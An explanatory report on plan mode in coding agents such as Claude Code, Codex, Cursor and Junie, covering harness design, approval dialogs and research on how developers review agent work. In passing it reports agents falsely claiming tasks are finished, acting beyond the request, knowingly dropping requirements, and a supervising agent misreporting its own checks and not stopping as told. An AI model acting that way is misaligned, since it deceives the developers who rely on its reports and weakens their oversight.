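# Plan Mode and Coding Agents: How Tool Design Affects Whether Developers Review and Understand Their Code

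## Coding agents, harnesses and the developer's changed job

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it outputs a message that the task is done. A developer types a request in ordinary language, the agent works on it for seconds or hours, and the developer decides whether to keep the result. People who used to write code now spend much of their time directing an agent and checking its code. How well they check depends on them, and perhaps also on what the tool shows them and when.

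This report often uses four terms from ordinary software work. A *diff* shows the lines a change adds and removes. A *pull request* is a set of changes that someone submits for review before it is added to the shared code. A *test* is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with what the test's author expected. *Code review* means checking code that an agent or another person wrote.

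### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file. The *harness* is the program around the model that gives it instructions and tools, carries out its actions, and determines when to ask the user.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness and the model work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model as one long text, the prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control passes back to the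 user. Bolin calls everything between the user's request and that final message one *turn*, which could contain hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a plausible sequence of steps for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody sets these steps in advance. Each step's output feeds into the next request to the model, so an edit can depend on an error message that the developer never saw.

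The loop stops when the model produces a closing message, whether or not the work is correct. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a "like" button: the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it "believes works", though sometimes it doesn't. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw agents claim to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

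Most of the design choices that matter here are in the harness. Claude Code, for example, has several permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without the user's approval. Manual mode requires approval before file edits and shell commands. Other modes allow edits without approval, require the agent to write a plan first (plan mode), or have a second model screen actions instead of the user (auto mode). Switching modes changes how often the user is asked for approval but doesn't change the model.

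### From accepting lines to delegating tasks

The first widely used AI coding tools suggested a line or a few lines of code as the programmer typed, and the programmer accepted, modified or rejected them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as working inside a process that the developer leads. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers using GitHub Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. But each suggestion was short and appeared where the programmer was already working.

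Unlike a completion tool, a coding agent takes on a whole task, so the developer can leave while it works. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people, eight of them students, and asked them to recall times when they accepted output without careful evaluation. One contrasted the old routine of copying and pasting with Codex, where "you ask it one shot and it does it". Another described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back to inspect what it had built. A third scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Because the sample was small and the question asked for cases of careless acceptance, the interviews can't be used to estimate how common the habit is.

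The amount of code to check can also increase drastically. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner in another study whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. That is one person's report and probably an extreme case, but a developer who closely read 20,000 lines a week would have little time for other work.

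### How many developers use agents, and who decides what

In 2023, 44% of developers in Stack Overflow's annual survey used AI tools of any kind (*Getting ready for 2026 results*, 2026). Agents came later and spread faster: 31% of developers used them in the 2025 survey, and 59% did in the smaller poll behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). By October, 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents did so daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

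JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports higher numbers. In its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Claude Code led with 39% of developers, ahead of GitHub Copilot (21%), Codex (16%) and Cursor (12%).

These figures differ, as expected from surveys with different samples. JetBrains sells coding tools and weighted its sample to resemble the world's developers. Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, as Our World in Data points out, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The exact share is uncertain, but most professional developers almost certainly use agents now.

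Most developers who trust AI output attach conditions. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust it when they can easily verify it, and only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. At least by their own account, then, their trust depends mainly on verification.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

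A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, and about 2,400 words of output. At that rate, the agent takes something like forty actions in a session. Turns got longer as users delegated more, from about eight actions when the user kept control of execution to about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions too.

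Experts' prompts also lead to more work by the agent. A prompt from a user whom the model rated as a novice led to about five actions and 600 words, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Experts therefore have more to check, but they may not be better equipped to check the code, because Anthropic measured expertise at the task, which need not include programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. That accountant may catch a wrong total immediately and still be unable to read the code that produced it.

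Anthropic counted a session as a *verified success* if a classifier judged that the user had reached their goal and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded only slightly more often than everyone else (34% versus 29%).

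The findings call for caution because Anthropic makes the product, a model produced the ratings by reading transcripts, and the researchers could not see whether anyone kept the code. They also excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total. More importantly, they measured who made each decision, so although the agent made roughly 80% of the execution decisions, the study does not show how many of those a person later looked at.

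### Approving a plan, approving an action, reviewing code, understanding code

People say "I checked it" about several different things. In the like button example, the agent might first propose storing each like in a new database table and showing a count beside every post. A developer who agrees has approved a plan, which describes code that does not exist yet. Midway through, the agent might ask to run a command that alters the database. Allowing this is action approval, and the database changes even if the command never appears in the code. Reading the final diff for mistakes is code review.

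A developer understands the code if they can afterwards say what it contains, why it is there and what would happen if someone changed it. For example, a developer who understands the feature for liking posts can explain, without asking the agent, what stops one user from liking the same post twenty times.

A person can do any one of these without the others, and there is some evidence that people do. A survey by Wu and colleagues found little apparent link between carefully reviewing code and carefully reviewing agent actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all agent-written code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who specifically inspect diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive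 types of action unread, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The percentages are rough estimates because they rely on self-reports from a sample recruited through LinkedIn and the paid-survey site Prolific.

Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman without formal software training who ran a healthcare practice's platform that coding agents had written. She described each feature, approved or revised the proposed approach, tried the result in a private copy of the system and decided what went live. She could not realistically read the source code, so tests and a separate reviewing agent checked it before she tried anything out. This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. It worked less well for backups, where several monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. One case is little evidence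 of how common this is, but it shows that a person can exercise real control over a system whose code they have not reviewed.

Developers can also review code without understanding it well. In the same survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% compared the agent's output against requirements, while 53% focused on understanding the approach behind the changes. A developer can confirm that a diff meets every requirement and still not know why the code is written the way it is. Conversely, an engineer who designed a module and knows it thoroughly might approve a small change to it without reading it.

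### What people already knew about supervising machines

Psychologists studied people who supervise automatic systems decades before language models wrote code. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her central point is that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators who no longer run the process lose the skill of running it, and knowledge of how a plant behaves comes mostly from controlling it and seeing the results. So operators must step in during emergencies, which demand more skill than usual, with less practice than they had before automation.

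Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Developers can similarly click through permission prompts without taking in what they are approving.

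A related failure is *complacency*, in which people stop checking automation that has been behaving predictably. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a PC flight simulation while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing what it missed. People did very well when watching for malfunctions was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both experts and novices are prone to complacency and that simple practice does not cure it. It also concludes that complacency arises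 when other tasks compete for attention, which is usually the case for a developer waiting for an agent.

Research on flight crews also describes an *out-of-the-loop* problem. People who only monitor an automated system lose track of its state, and then take longer to decide what to do when the automation fails. The most likely cause is that they passively receive information instead of actively working it out. Manual operators in the plants Bainbridge studied built up this awareness before taking over, arriving 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

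It is debatable how much of this applies to coding. The half-hour limit on attention seems a poor fit, because a diff, unlike a pressure gauge, can be read the next day. The arguments about fading skill and lost awareness fit better, because they depend on who does the work and not on how fast a fault develops. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about complex workplaces, raise a more general doubt about whether experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

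Still, this literature treats the operator's lapses as partly a design problem. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores levels between full manual control and full automation, which others had proposed as a way to keep the operator involved. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. A coding harness can let the developer follow its work by stopping with a plan, asking before every command, or presenting one small diff at a time, or it can run to the end and hand over two thousand changed lines.

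The tool may also matter less than its makers and critics think. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained about 2%. The study did not compare tools, so design could have a large effect or almost none. It also remains unclear which design choices make developers more or less likely to review and understand the code.

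## How plan mode works, from request to approval

In plan mode, a coding agent reads the code and writes a plan, and it is not supposed to edit source files until the user approves. Most of the well-known agents have a version of it. The closest outside look at Claude Code's version is Ronacher's *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?* (2025). Ronacher, a programmer, had never really used plan mode, so he talked to two people who liked it a lot and read through its prompts to see what he was missing.

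His post dates from December 17, 2025, and Anthropic changes the program often. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, which covers releases up to at least version 2.1.311, differs from his account on one important point: whether the software blocks the agent from editing or Anthropic only instructs the model not to.

### From the request to a finished plan

A user enters plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab to cycle through the permission modes or by typing `/plan` before a request. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default. From there, plan mode is three presses away, after manual mode and a mode that accepts edits. A team can also make plan mode the default for every terminal session in a project.

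The agent can also switch on plan mode. *Claude Code Tools*, a list of the 18 tools that Claude Code gave the model on December 9, 2025, includes one for entering plan mode and one for leaving it. Ronacher found that calling the entry tool has the same effect as pressing Shift+Tab.

Either way, the harness adds text to the prompt that forbids edits, commits, configuration changes and any tool that does more than read. The agent may write only to the file that will hold the plan. The harness repeats reminders during the session, but the standing instructions stay the same. Ronacher had expected more than what he called "a rather short predefined prompt".

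The added text also lays out four phases. Suppose the developer has asked for the "like" button again:

1. *Understanding.* The agent reads the code that displays posts and asks the developer questions, such as whether people can take a like back.
2. *Design.* It works out an approach, and may start further agents (*subagents*) to help, passing them the file names and background it has collected.
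3. *Review.* It reads the most important files more closely, compares the plan with the original request and asks any remaining questions.
4. *Final plan.* It writes the plan to the plan file.

These are suggestions to the model, and the harness cannot check whether the agent did the third phase before the fourth. The wording also changes between releases. *System Reminder*, a third party's copy of the instructions in version 2.1.63, has five phases and makes more use of parallel agents, but the plan file is still the only file the agent may edit.

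In the December 2025 version, Anthropic asked for a final plan that names the critical files and is short enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to execute. It also asked for the plan to include only the recommended approach, which keeps it short but can leave the developer unaware of the alternatives. For example, if the agent considered keeping a simple count on each post but chose a separate database table, the developer reads about the table and may never learn that the agent considered the count.

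The plan is a Markdown file saved in the `.claude/plans` folder in the user's home directory. It has no required structure. One example, from Anthropic's training material, is a plan for a page where people can look up the status of their claims. It contains no code. It names three files, divides the work into three steps, and mentions one risk: another service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the page must store results and reuse them. As proof that the work is done, it lists a test file covering the four possible claim states and a screenshot that should match an approved design.

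When the plan file is ready, the agent calls the tool for leaving plan mode. The harness reads the plan from the file on disk, not from the tool call, then shows it to the user and asks for a decision. Anthropic's description of the tool restricts it to tasks that involve writing code, so a question about how the login system works shouldn't end in an approval dialog.

Many tasks skip plan mode entirely. Anthropic's guide recommends skipping the plan when the developer could describe the diff in one sentence, and using plan mode when the approach is uncertain, the change touches several files, or the developer doesn't know the code well.

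### What the software blocks and what the model is only told

Ronacher found that the tools for reading and editing files stayed available throughout plan mode, although he had assumed the editing tools would become read-only. The agent used the ordinary edit tool to write its plan. Apart from the instructions, he found "no other enforcement from what I can tell".

That observation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a tool can be on the model's list even if the harness blocks it from running. Ronacher was mostly studying the prompts. He also describes himself as a devoted user of bypass mode (he calls it YOLO mode), the one setup in which plan mode's blocks don't apply today. Anthropic may have added the block after December 2025, or it may have already existed and his setup hid it.

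As of November 2026, Anthropic states that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where bypass permissions are available. In those sessions, the model is still told to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit anyway, the edit goes through without a permission prompt. Only a few actions still trigger a prompt, such as a command to delete the user's home directory.

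This exception applies whenever bypass mode is available, even if the developer never switches it on. A developer can start Claude Code with an option that only adds bypass mode to the Shift+Tab cycle, and that is enough to remove plan mode's blocks. The source code is then protected only by the model following its instructions. The exception covers only the interactive terminal. The blocks still apply in the VS Code editor's chat panel and in runs without a user present.

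Anthropic writes in its training material that "Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan". This is true of most sessions but not of those where bypass mode is available, an exception the material omits. Developers who make bypass mode available presumably want the fewest interruptions, and some may use plan mode as their only remaining checkpoint.

Shell commands need separate treatment because they can overwrite a file as easily as an edit tool can. Where bypass permissions are available in the terminal, Claude Code doesn't check commands during planning. Otherwise, auto mode's second model, the classifier, reviews them by default. If auto mode is unavailable or the user has turned this setting off, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. So with default settings, a developer may see no prompts about commands during a planning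 session, even though some ran.

Other companies set different limits on the model during planning. Google's Gemini CLI, another terminal agent, gives it only a subset of its tools, as Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) explain in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*. In xAI's version, the harness rejects every edit outside the plan file, even when the user has told it to approve everything. But xAI's *Plan Mode*, updated in July 2026, acknowledges that shell commands can still write to files by redirecting output into them, and that the block doesn't apply to subagents.

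Codex relies on instructions too. In early 2026, the prompt in an OpenAI code change titled *Improve plan mode prompt* prohibited any "mutating or execution actions" in plan mode. Codex also runs inside a sandbox, which the operating system enforces, but OpenAI's *Codex* documentation says the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace. Because the workspace contains the project's source code, the sandbox protects that code less than it protects the rest of the computer. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee can choose the separate Read Only setting, which OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists under the `/permissions` command.

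None of these sources measures how often a model breaks the rule against editing. If models nearly always comply, most developers would never notice whether a tool blocks edits or only tells the model not to make them. The difference matters when a model doesn't comply, and the developer, who has been told that nothing will change yet, has little reason to watch for edits.

### The approval dialog

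Once the plan is on the screen, Claude Code offers three choices. As of November 2026 they read:

- "Yes, and use auto mode": the agent starts work in auto mode, which lets ordinary edits to the project's files run without review.
- "Yes, manually approve edits": the agent starts work, and the developer reviews each edit individually.
- "No, keep planning": plan mode stays on, and the developer tells the agent what to change.

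The wording of the first option depends on the session. If auto mode isn't available, for example because an organization has turned it off, the option is "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the developer started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it becomes "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session".

Each "yes" therefore approves the plan and sets how closely the developer will supervise the work. A developer who is confident that likes belong in a separate table but unsure that the agent will write the database change correctly can pick the second option, but must then approve every edit one at a time. Neither "yes" restores the mode that was on before planning, so someone who had been working in manual mode and picks the first option has fewer checks after planning than before.

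Developers can reverse this choice at any point by changing the permission mode. But the agent starts editing as soon as they approve the plan, so a developer who changes their mind has to catch up with work already under way.

A developer can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and edit it directly before the agent proceeds. Deleting the line about showing a count beside every post is faster than explaining in chat why it should go, and it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the explanation.

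An optional setting, `showClearContextOnPlanAccept`, adds a choice at the top of the list that approves the plan and clears the planning context, meaning the conversation and file contents from planning. This removes clutter, but the plan then has to contain everything that matters. If the developer said during planning that the login page was off limits, and the agent left this out of the plan file, the agent that writes the code may have no record of it.

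Pressing Shift+Tab leaves plan mode at any point except the approval prompt, where it approves the plan. Anthropic documents this and recommends pressing Esc first, but a developer who wants to abandon the plan and presses Shift+Tab out of habit will start the edits instead. It is unclear how often this happens, though a design change could easily prevent it.

Ronacher concluded that the dialog was the one part of plan mode he couldn't reproduce himself. Anyone can ask an agent to write a plan to a file, and a saved prompt could supply the four phases. But the harness shows the dialog only when the agent calls the exit tool and the plan file is in the right place. The dialog may be plan mode's main contribution to holding a developer's attention, because work stops until someone responds to it.

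### How other tools present the plan

Cursor's *Plan mode*, JetBrains' *Plan Mode* (for its agent Junie) and xAI's tool follow much the same sequence, in which the agent explores the code, writes a plan and waits. For Codex, the exact wording comes from OpenAI's open-source code. A January 2026 change titled *TUI* (text-based user interface) created the approval dialog, and about a week later Cunningham's *Plan mode* gave the plan its own highlighted block on the screen. The tools differ in how they show the plan and what happens after approval.

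| Tool and date | Where the plan appears | How the developer changes it | What approval does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | In the session, with the approval dialog | Edits it in a text editor, or keeps planning | Starts coding in the permission mode named in the chosen option |
| Cursor, June 2026 | As a file that opens in the editor | Edits the file, or asks in chat | "Build" starts coding and switches from Plan to Agent mode |
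| Codex, January 2026 | As a highlighted block in the terminal | Asks in chat | "Yes, implement this plan" switches to Execute mode and starts coding |
| Junie, June 2026 | In a view with tabs, and as a Markdown file | Asks in chat, or opens the file | "Confirm and implement" starts coding |
| xAI's agent, July 2026 | In a preview that opens when planning ends | Comments on particular lines, or requests changes | Pressing `a` starts coding, and any earlier automatic-approval setting returns |

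Codex has the simplest dialog of the five. It shows the question "Implement this plan?" with two answers, "Yes" and "No, stay in Plan mode". "Yes" is selected by default, so pressing Enter approves the plan. The harness then sends the model the message "Implement the plan." as if the developer had typed it. Unlike Claude Code's dialog, this one doesn't include a choice of how closely to supervise the agent. What the agent may do without asking depends on the `/permissions` setting the developer chose earlier. This separates approving the plan from choosing the level of supervision, but a developer may not remember which setting is on.

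In *Feature request (Plan mode): add an optional message box*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that the VS Code version of Codex let them approve or deny a plan but gave them nowhere to add instructions for carrying it out, and that putting those instructions in a standing file didn't always work. xAI's agent comes close to what this user wanted. A developer can select a line or range of lines in the plan, attach a comment and approve the plan with the comments pending.

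Commenting on a line also requires finding it, which is at least some evidence that the person read that part of the plan, while a single keystroke on "Yes" provides none. xAI has also made the preview hard to skip. It opens even if the plan is empty or the user has set the agent to approve everything automatically.

Junie produces the most elaborate document. JetBrains describes tabs for requirements, technical design, testing and delivery steps, with fewer for simple tasks. This looks more like a software team's design document than a to-do list. When the plan is ready, the developer can confirm it, view it in full, open the file, or save it and stop. The save option is useful because it lets a developer show the plan to a colleague before starting the work. But viewing the full plan is optional, so a developer can approve a four-tab document without opening any of the tabs.

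Cursor stores the plan as a file from the beginning, by default in the user's home directory. One click moves it into the project, where the rest of the team can read it. *Plan Mode*, a second page of Cursor's documentation, recommends undoing the changes when the result is wrong, making the plan more specific and running it again. Developers who follow that advice will read the plan at least twice, the second time knowing what went wrong.

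The "Build" button has annoyed some users. In *Plan mode*, a June 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, one user complained that clicking it switched the session into Agent mode, which made planning and coding feel like two different products. They wanted to refine the plan, build part of it, adjust the plan and build again without changing modes. Cursor's staff noted the request but did not commit to it. Another user asked for a way to start the build in a new conversation and learned that a "Build in New Agent" button already existed, but it appeared only after opening the plan in a particular view and selecting at least one to-do item.

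The companies also seem to have different readers in mind. Anthropic asked in its instructions for a plan that someone could scan quickly. OpenAI asked in its early 2026 instructions for Codex for a plan that is "decision complete", meaning that whoever implements it has no decisions left to make. An engineer could start work from such a plan at once, but the person approving it has more to check and more to read, and can approve it in OpenAI's dialog with one press of Enter.

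### Why some tools have no plan mode

Zechner (2025) built Pi, a small terminal agent, for his own use. His design rule, given in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, was "if I don't need it, it won't be built". Pi gives the model four tools (read, write, edit and run a command) and has no plan mode. According to an online summary of the post, also titled *What I Learned Building an Opinionated and Minimal Coding Agent*, this is because Zechner prefers to work out a plan with the agent in an ordinary file called `PLAN.md`, where he can see more of what is going on than in a planning mode that leaves no record.

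Prompt length is another reason. KDnuggets' *Working with Pi Coding Agents* reports that comparable agents send the model 7,000 to 10,000 tokens of standing instructions (a token is a word or part of one), while pi sends fewer than 1,000. Because standing instructions are part of every prompt, a feature that needs its own instructions adds tokens even when nobody is using it.

Zechner also objects to harnesses that make hidden prompt changes and inject reminders. In a 2026 talk, which AI Engineer summarized, he argued that these practices alter an agent's behavior in ways developers can't easily inspect or control. Claude Code's plan mode is a fair example of both. A developer who presses Shift+Tab sees a new label in the status bar but not the text sent to the model, which Ronacher had to investigate to find.

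Ronacher's habits are close to Zechner's. He has the agent ask him questions, answers them in his text editor and goes back and forth until he is reasonably happy with the resulting file. He feels more in control with a file he can read and edit before the agent acts on it, whereas Claude Code keeps its plan in a folder that most people will never open. He wondered why he should have to switch modes when he could ask the model to plan with him, though he granted that other people might find switching natural.

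This approach demands more of the developer. Answering questions in writing and editing the file help the developer think the plan through, and someone who does both probably knows it better than someone who just pressed Enter to approve it. But pi doesn't require either step, so the approach suits people who would have read the plan anyway. Pi also has no permission prompts, so it won't stop the agent from starting on the code before the developer has read the plan.

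Some pi users evidently want the checkpoint, because an add-on now supplies one. *Plannotator Meets Pi*, by backnotprop, describes an extension that gives pi a file-based plan mode and a browser page for reviewing and annotating the plan. Zechner designed pi for additions like this, so users who want plan mode can still have it even though the core leaves it out.

Amp, another coding agent, did have a plan mode. Ronacher mentioned in December 2025 that Amp was removing it but gave no reason, so Amp's developers may not have had the same reason as Zechner.

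## What a developer checks when approving a plan

Suppose a developer who runs a subscription website asks an agent in plan mode to "add account deletion". The agent reads the code and writes this plan:

1. Add a "Delete account" button to the settings page, with a box that asks the customer to confirm.
2. Add an endpoint (an address on the server that the page calls) that deletes the account and its associated data.
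3. Log the customer out and send a confirmation email.
4. Test that a deleted customer can no longer log in.

The plan also names the four files that will change. It doesn't specify who may call the endpoint, what happens to the customer's invoices, or whether anyone can undo a deletion. It still reads well, and many developers would probably approve it.

### What a plan can reveal

A plan is a good place to catch a misread request. If the developer wanted staff to be able to remove spam accounts, step 1 shows the mistake, because it puts the button on the customer's own settings page. A plan can also reveal a wrong approach. A developer who knows that the site already has a service for changing accounts can see that a new endpoint would duplicate it. If the file list included the login system, the developer could ask why. The developer can make each correction in a sentence at this stage,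 but later it could mean discarding a finished diff.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one practitioner who reviews the plan when a request is vague, before the agent "does a ton of work", and another who finds that code built from "your own specification is a lot less effort to review". The second practitioner wrote the specification, though, and approving one that an agent wrote may not help as much.

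Adding limits to the plan may be as useful as checking it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues with 76 paired scenarios. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never acted outside the request when the prompt listed what it was and wasn't authorized to do. Without that list, it did so in 17.1% of runs. This suggests that adding "do not touch the billing code" to the deletion plan is useful even if the developer changes nothing else.

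### How the code settles what the plan leaves open

The agent can't write the endpoint without answering the three open questions in some way.

The endpoint could take the number of the account to delete from the request and check only that the caller has logged in. Any customer could then delete another customer's account by sending that account's number. With a change of perhaps a line or two, the endpoint could instead take the number from the caller's login session. This would prevent customers from deleting each other's accounts, but support staff would have no way to delete an account for someone.

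Programmers choose a database setting that determines what happens to linked records, such as invoices, when a customer is deleted. Under the "cascade" setting, deleting a customer also deletes that customer's invoices, which many countries require businesses to keep for years. Other settings keep the invoices but remove their link to the customer, or block the deletion of any customer who has invoices. If someone chose "cascade" years ago, the setting won't appear in the diff.

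When a customer deletes an account, the code can erase it permanently or mark it as deleted and hide it. A customer who clicked by mistake can recover an erased account only from backups, but hiding the account keeps personal data that the customer may have wanted gone.

All these versions fit the plan. They would probably all pass the test in step 4 too, because a deleted customer can't log in under any of them.

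*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that agents often fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions and have trouble recognizing that information is missing. Once the code exists, a reader can't easily tell which assumptions came from the developer. Someone who later finds that deleting a customer also deletes the invoices may reasonably think a colleague intended that.

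Decisions like these can take a long time to reverse. *Unsupervised Work* (crisu83, 2026), by the developer of the coding agent Acolyte, describes an agent that chose to pass tool calls as plain text and parse them with pattern matching instead of using a structured format. Nothing broke, but undoing the choice later took nearly a week.

Ordinary bugs are even harder for a developer to catch in a plan, because the agent hasn't made them yet. For example, the agent might later write a query that accidentally deletes every account with a blank email address, but the developer won't find that mistake in the plan.

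### Whether agents follow approved plans

Even a complete plan helps only if the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of whether agents follow their plans, calls such plans "advisory" because nothing enforces them. It analyzed 21,120 runs in which an agent called SWE-agent, using one of four models, tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

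Liu and colleagues gave each run three scores between 0 and 1. *Phase compliance* (PPC) is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, *order compliance* (POC) is the share that it carried out in the right order, and *fidelity* (PPF) falls when the agent does things outside the plan. Overall plan compliance is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases in the right order and added nothing. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives about 0.63 overall.

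Compliance varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the planned phases but often skipped some of them. Devstral-small usually carried out every phase in order but added unplanned work. When the plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first. Across the four models, compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of bugs. Liu and colleagues suspect that file contents and error messages crowd out the plan as a run gets longer. Repeating the plan every five steps helped the agents fix more bugs.

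In the same study, a plan with a phase missing could do more harm than no plan at all, so a developer who approves an incomplete plan may make the agent's work worse. However, the plans tested were generic workflows written by researchers, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The scores also don't measure whether an agent built what a particular person had approved.

Abdo and Brom come closer to that question. They examined logs from nine features of their own projects, built with Claude Code. A user approved every stage, and each task listed the files that the agent could change. After each block of tasks, the agent in charge compared the files on disk with those lists. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, mostly caused by requests Abdo and Brom made midway or by the surrounding software. The agents doing the tasks left only one undeclared change in the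 project folder.

This is encouraging, but 11 is probably an undercount, because the agent in charge ran and recorded its own checks and logged some other undeclared changes as clean. It was also supposed to stop work whenever it found an undeclared change, but did so in only four of the flagged cases. More importantly for the deletion plan, the check only compared which files changed with those named in the plan, so code that deletes the invoices would pass if it was in one of the four named files.

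Agents can also break a requirement that they have read. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes cases where an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't for a reason it finds acceptable. For example, if the deletion plan required customers to re-enter their password, the agent might consider adding that step and then leave it out because customers have already logged in.

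Some departures from the plan are improvements. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that some successful runs included steps outside the plan that appeared productive. For example, most developers would welcome an ownership check that the agent added to the deletion endpoint, even if the plan didn't include it. Developers don't get a second approval dialog for either kind of departure, so they have to find both in the code.

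### How the design of a plan shapes the reading

People are more likely to read a plan that they can scan quickly, as Anthropic intended, but a short plan has to leave things out. For example, "Deletes the account and its associated data" is easy to scan because it doesn't list the data to be deleted.

Developers' saved plans tend to contain the same kinds of information as the deletion plan. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 plan files. Of these, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on files and locations, and 40 on testing. Only 21 had a section on design constraints and decisions, and none was mainly about clarifying requirements. However, 66 of the files came from one project, so the counts may mostly reflect one team's habits. The plans averaged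 876 words, about four minutes of reading, and the longest had more than 5,000.

The plan gives only the recommended approach, so the developer has to know to ask about the alternatives. Anthropic's training course *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* advises engineers to ask. This is good advice, and following it would probably bring up the choice between erasing an account and hiding it.

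*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has a checklist that could help. It says a plan is ready for approval when it identifies, among other things, explicit exclusions, external side effects, a recovery route and any decisions a person still has to make. All three gaps in the deletion plan could naturally go under a heading for outstanding decisions, provided the agent or the developer notices them.

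Timing is harder to fix, because the agent writes the plan before it has tried anything. Partway through, it might discover that the payment company refuses to remove a customer with an unpaid bill. It then has to choose whether to leave the account in place, cancel the bill, or delete only part of the data, and the developer approved none of these.

Finally, approving the plan also starts the work, so stopping to ask about invoices delays the feature. crisu83 argues that approval can weaken the later review, because a developer who sees something odd in the diff may wonder whether they already agreed to it and be less inclined to object. This is plausible, but crisu83 offers no data for it or for the claim that every developer skims plans.

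### What the 39% rejection rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the one large-scale figure on how people respond to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes to mean that people scrutinize plans more.

That is probably at least partly right. Someone who rejects a plan has usually read enough of it to want something different, so the 39% rejection rate makes it unlikely that everyone just presses Enter.

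But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a plan contains many decisions and a permission request contains one. If a developer rejected each request independently 3% of the time, the chance of at least one rejection in sixteen requests would be about 39%. So a developer could reject about 39% of sixteen-part plans while giving each decision no more attention than a routine command. Most commands are also harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful reader would reject few of them.

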